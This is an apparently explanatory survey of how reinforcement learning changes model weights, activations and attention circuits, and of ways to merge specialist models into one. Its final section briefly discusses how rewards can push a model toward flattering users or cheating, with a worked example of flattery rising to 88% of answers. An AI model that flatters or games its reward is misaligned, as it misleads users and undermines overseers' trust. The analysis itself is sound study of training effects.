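Benchmarks and repeated sampling measure what a model can do before and after RL, but not what training changed in the network. Some researchers study those changes by subtracting the old weights from the new ones and examining the differences. Others run the model from before and after training on the same text and compare the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Both comparisons can help show whether a trained skill has its own part of the network and why RL often disturbs other skills less than SFT does.

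### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models before and after RL, counting a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights unchanged. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86%, despite its very long training. SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. The changes from RL were spread over nearly all layers, so the "subnetwork" in the title is not a compact module.

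The team then repeated two training runs, this time freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. With one RL method, the partly frozen model scored 72.2% on MATH500, against 69.8% for the original. All its weights ended within 0.0001 of the original's, but that tolerance is ten times looser than the one used to define a change, so the match is less close than it sounds.

Most of the "unchanged" weights had received updates. Training software usually runs models in bfloat16 (BF16), a number format with two to three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) examined single RL steps in models from three families. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same BF16 value after the step. Rounding hides any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a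 weight's size. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 to get a new BF16 value, and at a learning rate of 0.000003 this movement takes around 26 ordinary steps in the same direction. The software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count in *The Path Not Taken*, using a test that matches BF16 rounding. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. When they raised the RL learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding by Shenfeld's team that the sparsity vanishes when the whole model runs in a 32-bit format. RL therefore makes small changes to most weights.

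Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small changes mainly to the training data. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference. Their explanation agrees with the earlier experiments in which training on a model's own samples reduced forgetting. But several comparisons use published models with different training recipes, so different learning rates may also contribute.

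### Where the changes fall

The starting model partly determines which weights RL visibly changes, whatever the subject of training. RL on mathematics and RL on programming would change different weights if each subject had a separate region in the network. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, two on code and two on mixtures. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in either. In the layer they report, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the weight matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

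Rotating the weights of some layers in a way that left the model's outputs the same reduced those layers' overlap with an ordinary run to chance. The same function can therefore depend on different individual weights, which makes it hard to identify a skill from the positions of the weights that changed.

Zhu and colleagues used singular value decomposition to look for a pattern in those positions. This method splits a weight matrix into directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies signals along them. *Principal weights* are the largest entries when the matrix is rebuilt from the top directions alone. RL visibly changed fewer principal weights than chance would predict. It also left the top directions almost where they were, while SFT rotated them much more. The team found the same pattern in agents and in models trained on preferences. They argue that each RL step stays close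 to the current policy, and the pretrained network's structure then steers the change away from its most influential directions.

Rounding may also explain part of this, because large weights need larger changes before any change shows, and principal weights tend to be large. Rounding is less of a problem for the measurements of rotation and for an experiment in which the team limited which weights RL could change. The model learned worst when RL could change only the principal half of the weights. When the team froze the weights that were principal and not small, leaving about 70% trainable, the run closely followed ordinary RL.

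### RL and SFT on the same problems

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on school-level mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives percentage scores after one pass of GRPO and three passes of SFT.

| Test | Before | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 35 | 40 | 42 |
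| GSM8K (school word problems) | 80 | 78 | 56 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62 | 59 | 58 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 27 | 28 | 25 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68 | 47 | 33 |

Rajani and colleagues calculated the normalised size of the change in each weight matrix. It was 0.0010 to 0.0014 after RL and 0.04 to 0.07 after SFT, which is roughly 40 to 50 times as large. But the SFT learning rate was also about 50 times as high, which could explain nearly the whole difference. They acknowledge this and tried a higher rate for GRPO, but training became unstable and the model ended up worse than before.

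Both methods made their largest changes to the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. SFT also made large changes to the middle-layer MLPs, which earlier research links to stored facts. The team suspected that SFT had overwritten facts there, so they repeated the training with these blocks frozen. GPQA-Diamond rose to 36%, but MMLU was 57%, no better than with ordinary SFT. Training only the query and key matrices left MATH500 at 34%, slightly below the starting score. Neither result supports the idea that the matrices with the largest changes account for the gains or losses in scores.

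The size of two changes doesn't show whether they push the model in the same direction. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, used SFT to teach a model the contents of five long documents, followed by GRPO. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two weight changes in each matrix:

$$\cos(\Delta W_{\text{SFT}},\Delta W_{\text{RL}})=\frac{\langle\Delta W_{\text{SFT}},\Delta W_{\text{RL}}\rangle}{\lVert\Delta W_{\text{SFT}}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta W_{\text{RL}}\rVert}.$$

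A value of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are orthogonal. The values were close to 0 in almost every layer, but so are those for any two unrelated changes to a large matrix. For random changes to a matrix with a million entries, the typical value is about 0.001. Two separate SFT runs produced clearly correlated changes, while SFT and RL did not, which is more informative than the near-zero values alone.

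Tang and colleagues infer that knowledge from SFT and skill from RL can coexist without interference. Orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee this. Take the two changes

$$\Delta W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inner product of the two weight changes is $1-1=0$, so they are orthogonal. Yet for the input (0, 1), the first adds (0, 1) to the output and the second adds (0, −1), so they cancel. The team's argument assumes that inputs are spread roughly evenly over all directions, which makes such conflicts average out. Their better evidence comes from a practical test, in which adding an RL weight change to models that had learned about other software tools raised success by an average of 10.3 points. This technique is related to merging specialists.

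### Features the models share

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared activations instead of weights. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics problems from Huan's experiment, again one with GRPO and the other with SFT.

They then trained a *crosscoder*, a small network that takes the activations of the original and trained models for the same token and has to reconstruct both from a shared list of features. Only a few features can be active at a time, which encourages each to stand for something recognisable. Each feature $k$ has a separate output vector for each model, $w_k^{\text{base}}$ and $w_k^{\text{trained}}$. Their relative sizes show how specific the feature is to the trained model:

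$$\frac{\lVert w_k^{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}{\lVert w_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert w_k^{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}.$$

A feature with a score of 0.5 is equally strong before and after training, while one near 1 is new and one near 0 has been lost. Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT left many features above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, whereas RL left few at either extreme. The features most specific to the SFT model mostly appeared early and stayed, while those most specific to the RL model kept changing until late in training. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same contrast.

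The benchmark scores are consistent with this. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT. However, the SFT learning rate was again 50 times the RL rate.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that account for RL's gains beyond mathematics. From five other benchmarks, they took the questions that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right, and kept the features that were consistently more active in the RL model. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Setting them to a high value in the original models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

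Such interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but the choice of questions exaggerates their effect. The original model starts at 0% on these questions and the RL model at 100%, so anything that disturbs the answers can only raise the first score and lower the second. On PIQA, a further test, forcing the features to activate corrected 28% to 33% of the errors, but with two options per question, any change to a wrong answer corrects it. Disturbing the same number of random features would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

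### Attention heads that come and go

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which heads matter when a model begins to reason about a mathematics problem. They gave the model two versions of a prompt, one with a typical opening for a reasoning answer and the other with an ordinary opening. For every connection between components, they estimated how much the difference in its signal between the two prompts affected the model's prediction. The most important connections form a *circuit*, and a head is "emergent" if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not the original model's.

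Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT and with GRPO and extracted circuits every 100 steps. SFT added many attention heads to the circuits, about half of them by step 100, and most remained until the end. GRPO added fewer, and their number rose and fell with the reward. By step 2,500 of the main GRPO run, only one of the added heads remained.

Switching off about ten of the SFT heads lowered every benchmark score, often to nearly zero. The GRPO heads had mixed effects. When the team halved the strength of one group in the original model, AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, but MATH rose from 56% to 63%. The AIME drop is only three of 30 problems, but the results suggest that a head can help with one kind of mathematics and hinder another.

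A head's membership in a circuit also doesn't prove that a skill depends on that head. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, switching off the supposed reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. GRPO and SFT also differed less in Llama 3.2 1B, where GRPO eventually added many heads across the early and middle layers, much as SFT did.

### Whether a skill has its own place

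None of these studies found a region that holds only the trained skill. The changes from RL are spread across layers and overlap between subjects, and the same heads affect several tasks. Tang's transfer experiment suggests that a skill can still be separated as a *direction* of change, which developers can add to another model without knowing where the skill is stored.

RL may often disturb other skills less because its smaller changes leave more of the original features intact. But in the experiments by Rajani, Shi and Park, SFT had a learning rate 40 to 50 times higher than RL, so the difference in forgetting could come from the size of the steps rather than from learning by reward. Small changes also don't always prevent forgetting. Rajani's RL model lost 21 points on IFEval. Zhu found the usual RL pattern in the weights of agents trained on ALFWorld and WebShop, two of the environments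 in which Liu's agents lost skills they didn't practise. Zhu and Liu studied different models, but the comparison suggests that the pattern alone doesn't prevent forgetting. In the toy experiment behind RL's Razor, the change in the model's outputs predicted forgetting much better than the change in its weights.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, which control the strength of fixed patterns of change across many weights. With GRPO, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Some of the gain may come from better answer formatting, since the untrained model scored 88.2% in another evaluation. But the average score over six mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when RL could change all 7.6 billion weights.

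These fixed patterns are built from the top directions of each weight matrix, which, according to Zhu, ordinary RL mostly leaves alone. Avoiding those directions therefore can't be essential to learning from rewards. Llama models needed more trained parameters than Qwen models to reach the same performance. Most studies of what RL changes inside a model also use Qwen, so they may make the changes look smaller and tidier than they would be in a model whose pretraining prepared it less well for mathematics.

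## Combining several kinds of feedback in one model

RL on one domain usually improves that domain, so a developer can train a good specialist for each kind of work. But users expect one assistant to solve an equation, fix a bug and draft an email, sometimes in the same conversation. Running a dozen separate models is expensive, and each request would have to reach the right one. Developers have five main ways to get all the skills into a single model:

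- *Mixed RL* puts prompts from every domain into the same batches and scores each with its own reward.
- *Sequential RL*, also called cascade RL, trains on one domain after another.
- *SFT on specialists' answers* trains one model to imitate what several finished specialists wrote.
- *Weight merging* combines the specialists' weights by arithmetic.
- *Multi-teacher on-policy distillation* lets one model write its own answers and uses the specialists to correct them token by token.

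### Conflicts between domains during RL

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, compared mixed and sequential RL on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used a checker for mathematics and a preference reward model for chat, and made two passes through each domain's data.

Sequential training caused two problems. One was forgetting, which was worst when Llama was trained on chat and then mathematics. Its average on three chat benchmarks, at least two of which allow negative scores, was −0.1, compared with 31.0 in the opposite order. The other was that early training made later training less effective. Qwen finished 9.6 points below a chat specialist on chat when it was trained on mathematics first, but only 1.3 points below a mathematics specialist on mathematics when it was trained on chat first.

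Cai and colleagues link this to entropy, a measure of how varied a model's next-token choices are. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model trained on chat after mathematics therefore tried a narrower range of answers in chat training than one that began with chat. This supports one explanation for why models in the earlier experiments learned logic less well late in a sequence, although the evidence is only a correlation.

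Mixing the domains didn't remove the conflict. Even when 90% of the prompts were mathematics, Qwen did worse at mathematics than a specialist model. Cai and colleagues found that the gradients for the two domains often pointed in partly opposite directions, so a step that helped one domain would hurt the other.

*Gradient surgery*, an older technique from multi-task learning, removes the opposing parts. Let $g$ and $h$ be the directions of weight change that most improve two domains. If their inner product is negative, the software replaces $g$ with

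$$g' = g-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h$$

and changes $h$ in the same way. Suppose a model has two weights, and the best direction is (3, 1) for chat and (−1, 1) for mathematics. The inner product is −2, so they conflict. Adding them gives (2, 2). The benefit of a small step to a domain is proportional to the step's inner product with that domain's direction, which is 8 for chat and 0 for mathematics. Surgery changes the two directions to (2, 2) and (−0.4, 1.2), which add up to (1.6, 3.2). The benefit to chat is still 8, but mathematics now gains 1.6.

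Cai and colleagues' method, Modular Gradient Surgery, does this separately for each part of the network, such as the attention block of one layer, so a conflict in one part doesn't change the updates to the others. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, five of which test instruction following or general abilities that the training didn't target.

| Training on mathematics and chat | Qwen | Llama |
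|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 39.7 | 27.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 42.0 | 21.5 |
| Mixed | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Mixed, surgery on the whole network | 44.2 | 30.1 |
| Mixed, surgery on each part | 44.9 | 30.2 |

Surgery raised the average by more than 4 points for both models, but working on each part separately improved on ordinary surgery by only 0.7 and 0.1 points. Working separately helped more when Llama had instruction following as a third training domain (32.6 against 30.3). About two thirds of Qwen's improvement over plain mixing came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Its mathematics average rose by only about one point.

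### Protecting earlier skills in a sequence

In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) instead tried to reduce the damage from sequential training. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, with 8,000 prompts for each.

| Model | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| After instruction following | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
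| After chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| After mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| All three stages with CARE-RL | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

In ordinary sequential RL, the instruction-following score rose by 9.9 points and then fell by 1.9 during later stages. To prevent such losses, CARE-RL records how each stage changed the weights of each layer and extracts the main directions of that change. In later stages, it multiplies the part of each update that continues in an earlier direction by 1.2 and the part that goes against one by 0.2, and leaves the rest unchanged.

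CARE-RL also uses a new judge for chat, which selects either an overall assessment or a rubric for each prompt. The new judge and the protection of earlier directions together raised the average across all benchmarks from 48.3 to 50.7. The judge alone raised it to 49.4 and the protection alone raised it to 49.5, so better rewards contributed about as much as reduced interference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested stronger protection, removing from later updates everything that lay along earlier directions. The model forgot less, but its average was only 48.7, evidently because changes that help an old skill can also help a new one. The experiments used one random seed and trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, so differences of a point or less are uncertain.

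### How on-policy distillation works

A developer who already has specialists can combine them without running RL on several domains together. The simplest method is to train a new model, the student, on the specialists' answers with SFT. The student then trains only on text that the specialists wrote, which may not include the mistakes it makes itself. For example, if the specialists always calculate 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 and the student writes 58 instead of 68, it has to continue from a mistake that never appeared in its training examples.

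This mismatch is known as exposure bias. The remedy is to let the student act and have the teacher guide it in the situations it actually reaches. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this remedy to earlier work on imitation learning, which showed that small errors can compound along a sequence. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length, so an answer twice as long can have four times the error.

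In *MOPD*, Ma and colleagues extend this idea to several teachers:

1. They use SFT on a broad set of examples to make one starting model.
2. They run RL on a separate copy for each domain. The finished specialists become the teachers, and their weights no longer change.
3. The student begins as another copy of the starting model. The software draws prompts from all the domains, and the student writes an answer to each.
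4. The software sends each answer to the teacher for that domain. The teacher reads the answer and, at every position, calculates the probability it would have given to each possible next token.
5. The software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then returns to step 3.

The loss in step 5 is the reverse KL divergence between student $\pi_\theta$ and teacher $\pi_d$, where $d$ is the domain of the prompt $x$:

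$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac1{|y|}\sum_t\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_d(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

The outer sum covers the positions in the student's answer $y$, and the inner sum covers the possible tokens $v$. Suppose the student has just written "17 × 4 =" and gives 68 a probability of 0.6, 58 a probability of 0.3 and everything else 0.1. The teacher's probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If "everything else" is a single token, the divergence at this position is

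$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05}\approx0.36.$$

Most of the penalty comes from 58, which is likely under the student but not under the teacher. The loss weights each term by the student's probability, so it mainly discourages outputs that the student is likely to write and the teacher is not. Forward KL weights the terms by the teacher's probabilities instead, so it penalises the student for giving low probability to any of the teacher's likely choices.

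Developers can also run the method in ordinary RL software by setting each sampled token's advantage to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student writes 58, the token gets $\ln(0.05/0.3)\approx-1.79$, and if it writes 68, it gets $\ln(0.9/0.6)\approx+0.41$. GRPO would give the same negative advantage to every token of the wrong answer, including the correct calculation of 17 × 20. Distillation corrects the specific token where the mistake occurs, and it still provides a training signal when every attempt at a problem fails.

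A teacher's feedback can be unreliable, though, after the student makes a mistake that the teacher would never make. Song and Zheng also point out that lowering the probability of a bad token doesn't identify a good replacement. If the student almost never writes the teacher's preferred token, the sampled-token version gives the student little direct help in learning it. Comparing the two models' full lists of probabilities avoids this problem but takes more memory.

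### The five routes compared

Ma and colleagues tested all five routes starting from the same SFT model, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows percentage scores on two mathematics contests, two instruction-following tests and one software-repair test.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0 |
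| Specialist for each domain | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Mixed RL | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Sequential RL | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 0.775 |
| SFT on specialists' answers | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 0.824 |
| Averaged weights | 47.8 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 88.8 | 39.6 | 0.328 |
| Summed weight changes | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 0.857 |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 0.937 |

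The normalised score is the share of each specialist's gain that the combined model achieved, averaged over the three domains. On SWE-bench Verified, the software specialist gained $51.2-35.8=15.4$ points over the starting model. Mixed RL gained $48.8-35.8=13.0$ points, so its share for software is $13.0/15.4\approx0.84$.

Distillation had the highest overall score and the most even results, with 91% to 95% of the specialist's gain in each domain. Some other methods did better in instruction following but worse elsewhere. Sequential RL kept 98% of the gain in instruction following, which was trained first, but only 57% in mathematics, which was trained second. Its mathematics score fell during the software stage.

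The distilled model's lead over mixed RL is less certain than the normalised scores suggest. More than half of the lead comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the distilled model fixed eight more of the 500 bugs in a single run. Its average on the two mathematics contests was only 0.2 points higher.

Distillation also needed fewer answers, levelling off after about 25,000 to 30,000 in instruction following and software, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to come close to the same performance. However, the specialists had already used a similar number for their own RL, so distillation doesn't reduce the total training needed. The clearer advantage is organisational, because separate teams can train specialists at the same time with their own rewards and settings, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to start again.

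Ma and colleagues also used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

| Benchmark | Before | Specialist | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
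| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| τ²-Telecom (tool use) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

The combined model matched or beat the specialist on five of the seven benchmarks. This is good evidence that the method works in a large production model. The comparison doesn't show that distillation beats mixed RL at this size, because it didn't include a mixed-RL version.

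### When long answers dominate

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from plain distillation. They trained specialists in mathematics, programming and instruction following from SmolLM3-3B-Base, a small open model, and distilled them into one student. The student achieved only 35.6% of the specialists' gain, compared with 49.3% for mixed RL.

The team first checked whether the teachers disagreed. When all three scored the same tokens, their highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than a factor of about 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Ignoring the tokens with the most disagreement made the student slightly worse, so disagreement was probably not the main problem. This is compatible with the gradient conflicts found in mixed RL, because two rewards can push shared weights in opposite directions even if the resulting specialists agree on most tokens.

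The main problem was the difference in answer length between domains. Answers in mathematics and programming averaged about 10,500 tokens, while those in instruction following averaged 409. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens used to compute each update, and the loss gave every token equal weight. The student achieved less than a quarter of the specialist's gain in instruction following.

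This may explain much of the difference from Ma's experiment, in which the student achieved 95% of the specialist's gain in instruction following. Ma's loss averages within each answer first, as GRPO does, so short answers count as much as long ones. The choice between these two averages can largely determine which skills the combined model acquires.

Gao and colleagues corrected the imbalance by giving each domain a third of the total token weight, which made each instruction-following token count about 48 times as much as a mathematics token. Equal token weight didn't keep the domains balanced, because a teacher's corrections become smaller as the student catches up with it, and domains with larger corrections then dominate the update. In one run with equal token weight, instruction following's share of the estimated update fell from 48.7% to about 9% within 25 steps.

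The team gave more weight to the domains where the student was still furthest from its teacher. Magnifying the smaller corrections instead gives more weight to domains that have already caught up, and a run that did this collapsed at step 74. When the team reused a batch of answers, they also recalculated the student's probabilities before each update. With all three changes, the student achieved 83.4% of the specialists' gain.

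### Merging weights without further training

Weight merging needs no new answers. If $\theta_0$ is the shared starting model and $\Delta_d$ is the change that RL made to it in domain $d$, averaging $N$ specialists gives

$$\theta=\theta_0+\frac1N\sum_{d=1}^N\Delta_d.$$

Averaging three specialists achieved 32.8% of the specialists' gain in Ma's experiment and 32.9% in Gao's. The average included only a third of each specialist's change. This would produce a third of the gain if scores rose in proportion to that change and the other two specialists' changes had no effect.

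*Task arithmetic* adds the changes, with a chosen multiplier, instead of averaging them. It achieved 0.857 in Ma's experiment and 71.7% in Gao's, where it beat both mixed RL and plain distillation. Small RL changes can therefore often coexist in one set of weights. But Ma and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the multipliers and the benchmark. Merging can also fail badly. When Cai and colleagues averaged their Qwen specialists in mathematics and chat, the score on a creative-writing test fell to −24.8, compared with 40.7 for mixed RL.

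Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, improve on simple addition by taking account of the inputs that each specialist's layers receive. Adding the changes applies the programming specialist's change to mathematical text and vice versa. Their method instead looks for one weight matrix that gives nearly the same outputs as each specialist on that specialist's own inputs. For a single layer, the solution is

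$$W=W_0+\Big(\sum_d\Delta_dG_d\Big)\Big(\sum_dG_d\Big)^{-1},$$

where $G_d$ summarises which input directions are common in domain $d$. If two domains used completely separate directions, the merged layer could reproduce both specialists exactly. The more their inputs overlap, the more it has to compromise.

They merged two specialists built on Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and tested the result on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The merged model averaged 61.1%, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the programming specialist. Overall, it achieved about 94% of each specialist's gain in that specialist's own domain. Part of the mathematics gain was easy to achieve, since the programming specialist alone had already achieved 58% of it.

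To measure $G_d$, the team had each specialist answer 256 problems, then discarded answers that were wrong or got stuck in repetition. A few of the mathematics answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so they contained a large share of the tokens and, as in distillation, could distort the balance between skills. Leaving them in reduced the merged model's AIME 2025 score to about that of task arithmetic.

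### Training pipelines in 2026

Developers have adopted multi-teacher distillation for some large models. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-V4* that this method entirely replaced the mixed-RL stage used for its previous model. The company trained separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, programming, agent work and instruction following, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). More than ten of these specialists became teachers for the final model.

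DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different subjects and also for different amounts of reasoning, with different penalties for long answers. The final model offers three modes, from quick replies to very long reasoning. Feedback can therefore shape how much effort a model spends on a problem, as well as which problems it can solve.

DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. It found that using only the sampled token made the updates noisy and often unstable. Ma and colleagues did not have this problem, and their sampled-token version scored 0.937, slightly better than the 0.909 of a version that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. The sampled token alone may be enough when all the teachers are close to the student, but Ma's result comes from a much smaller model than DeepSeek's.

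The Korean company Upstage used twelve specialists for a model with 250 billion parameters. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) divides them into three groups:

- Reasoning: mathematics, science and programming.
- Agents and tools: coding, general tool use, search, and work in one or several workspaces.
- Preferences and alignment: instruction following, human preference, safety, and abstention.

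Upstage still ran a stage of mixed RL before it trained the specialists, using many checkable tasks, mostly in science and mathematics. The final distillation used only the KL loss, with no reward for correct answers. The student therefore needed only one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group, so Upstage could include more varied prompts for the same amount of computation.

The finished model scored 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 15.4% for its predecessor. Upstage also changed the model's size, design and pretraining data, so the improvement can't be credited to distillation. The main evaluation compares the model with other companies' models but not with its twelve teachers, so it doesn't show how much of each specialist's skill the model kept.

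### How far a teacher can take the student

The KL loss is lowest when the student exactly matches its teacher, so it gives no reward for finding a better answer. Direct RL, by contrast, can keep improving a model as long as some attempts succeed. Upstage deliberately accepted this limit of the KL loss because its aim was to match the specialists.

Ma and colleagues showed that better teachers could raise the limit. Starting from the distilled model, they trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, then distilled these specialists back into the student model. The new specialists scored 1.030 on the normalised scale, and the student's score rose from 0.937 to 0.986.

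When the team replaced the mathematics specialist with a stronger outside teacher, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, distillation lowered the student's AIME 2026 score from 54.5% to 51.6%. With the version that used 64 tokens, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4%. At the start, the outside model's probabilities were almost five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were, measured by KL divergence. Apparently a student can use a teacher's corrections only if the two models are close enough, which is an advantage of training all the specialists from one starting model.

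A student model can still outperform its teachers. Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, combined two specialist teachers that plan a robot's actions and call software tools to carry them out. One worked with objects on a table and the other in simulated kitchens, with different robots, cameras and tools. The combined model succeeded in 72.9% of the table tasks and 44.8% of the kitchen tasks, averaging 58.9%. The two specialists averaged 56.9% on their own tasks, and models made by mixed RL, SFT or weight merging fell below that.

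The two-point lead over the specialists is small, and the kitchen result has a margin of error of about six points because it comes from a single run of 250 attempts. The 13-point lead over mixed RL on long table tasks is more informative. A long task can fail because of one slightly wrong coordinate, which the specialist can identify, but a single score for success or failure doesn't show where the error was. Here, detailed corrections helped more than the freedom to exceed the teacher, although a longer RL run might have changed the result.

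### Do specialists last?

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a well-known case of a general model overtaking a specialist. OpenAI built the specialist, o1-ioi, by giving its reasoning model o1 further RL on programming and adding hand-designed strategies for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. o1-ioi divided each problem into parts, wrote thousands of programs, grouped and ranked them, and chose which to submit. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, which placed it near the middle of the rankings.

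OpenAI later tested o3, a newer model, on the same problems without those strategies. It scored 395.64 points under the same limit, enough for a gold medal. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, o3 reached a rating of 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi. o3 had learned some tactics through RL, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

This is strong evidence that more RL can make hand-built strategies unnecessary. It is weaker evidence against specialised training, because o3 was a more capable model and its RL also included programming. A fair test would compare a general model and a specialist trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation.

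Companies still build specialist models for sale. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes one in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a general model with public weights, continued its pretraining mainly on code, and then ran RL on realistic programming tasks with the same kinds of tools the model has in the product. Such a model can be worth building even if a larger general model is better at programming, because it can cost less to run and its training can match its users' work.

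Specialists also remain useful to developers who never release them. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Upstage use them as temporary teachers in their pipelines, and can replace one without repeating the RL for the others.

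## What feedback changes besides the skill it scores

Each reward measures only some qualities of an answer, whether the model being trained is general or specialised. But training can also change how varied a model's answers are, how readily it admits ignorance, whether it flatters the user and whether it cheats.

A quality that the reward doesn't measure can drift, as an unpractised skill does when training changes the weights it relies on. Training can also reduce the quality because answers without it score higher, even if only slightly. Suppose a model flatters the user in half its answers, and a flattering answer always earns 0.1 more than a frank one. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.1/0.05}\approx7.4$, so the model would flatter the user in 88% of its answers. Extra practice can repair drift, but training will keep working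 against the quality for as long as the reward favours answers without it.

### Losses after preference training

InstructGPT's lower scores on public tests in 2022 look like drift. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for the reward model, 45.6% were requests for open-ended writing, while only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text and 1.9% were requests to extract information. The table shows results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when each test prompt included some worked examples.

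| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RL | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
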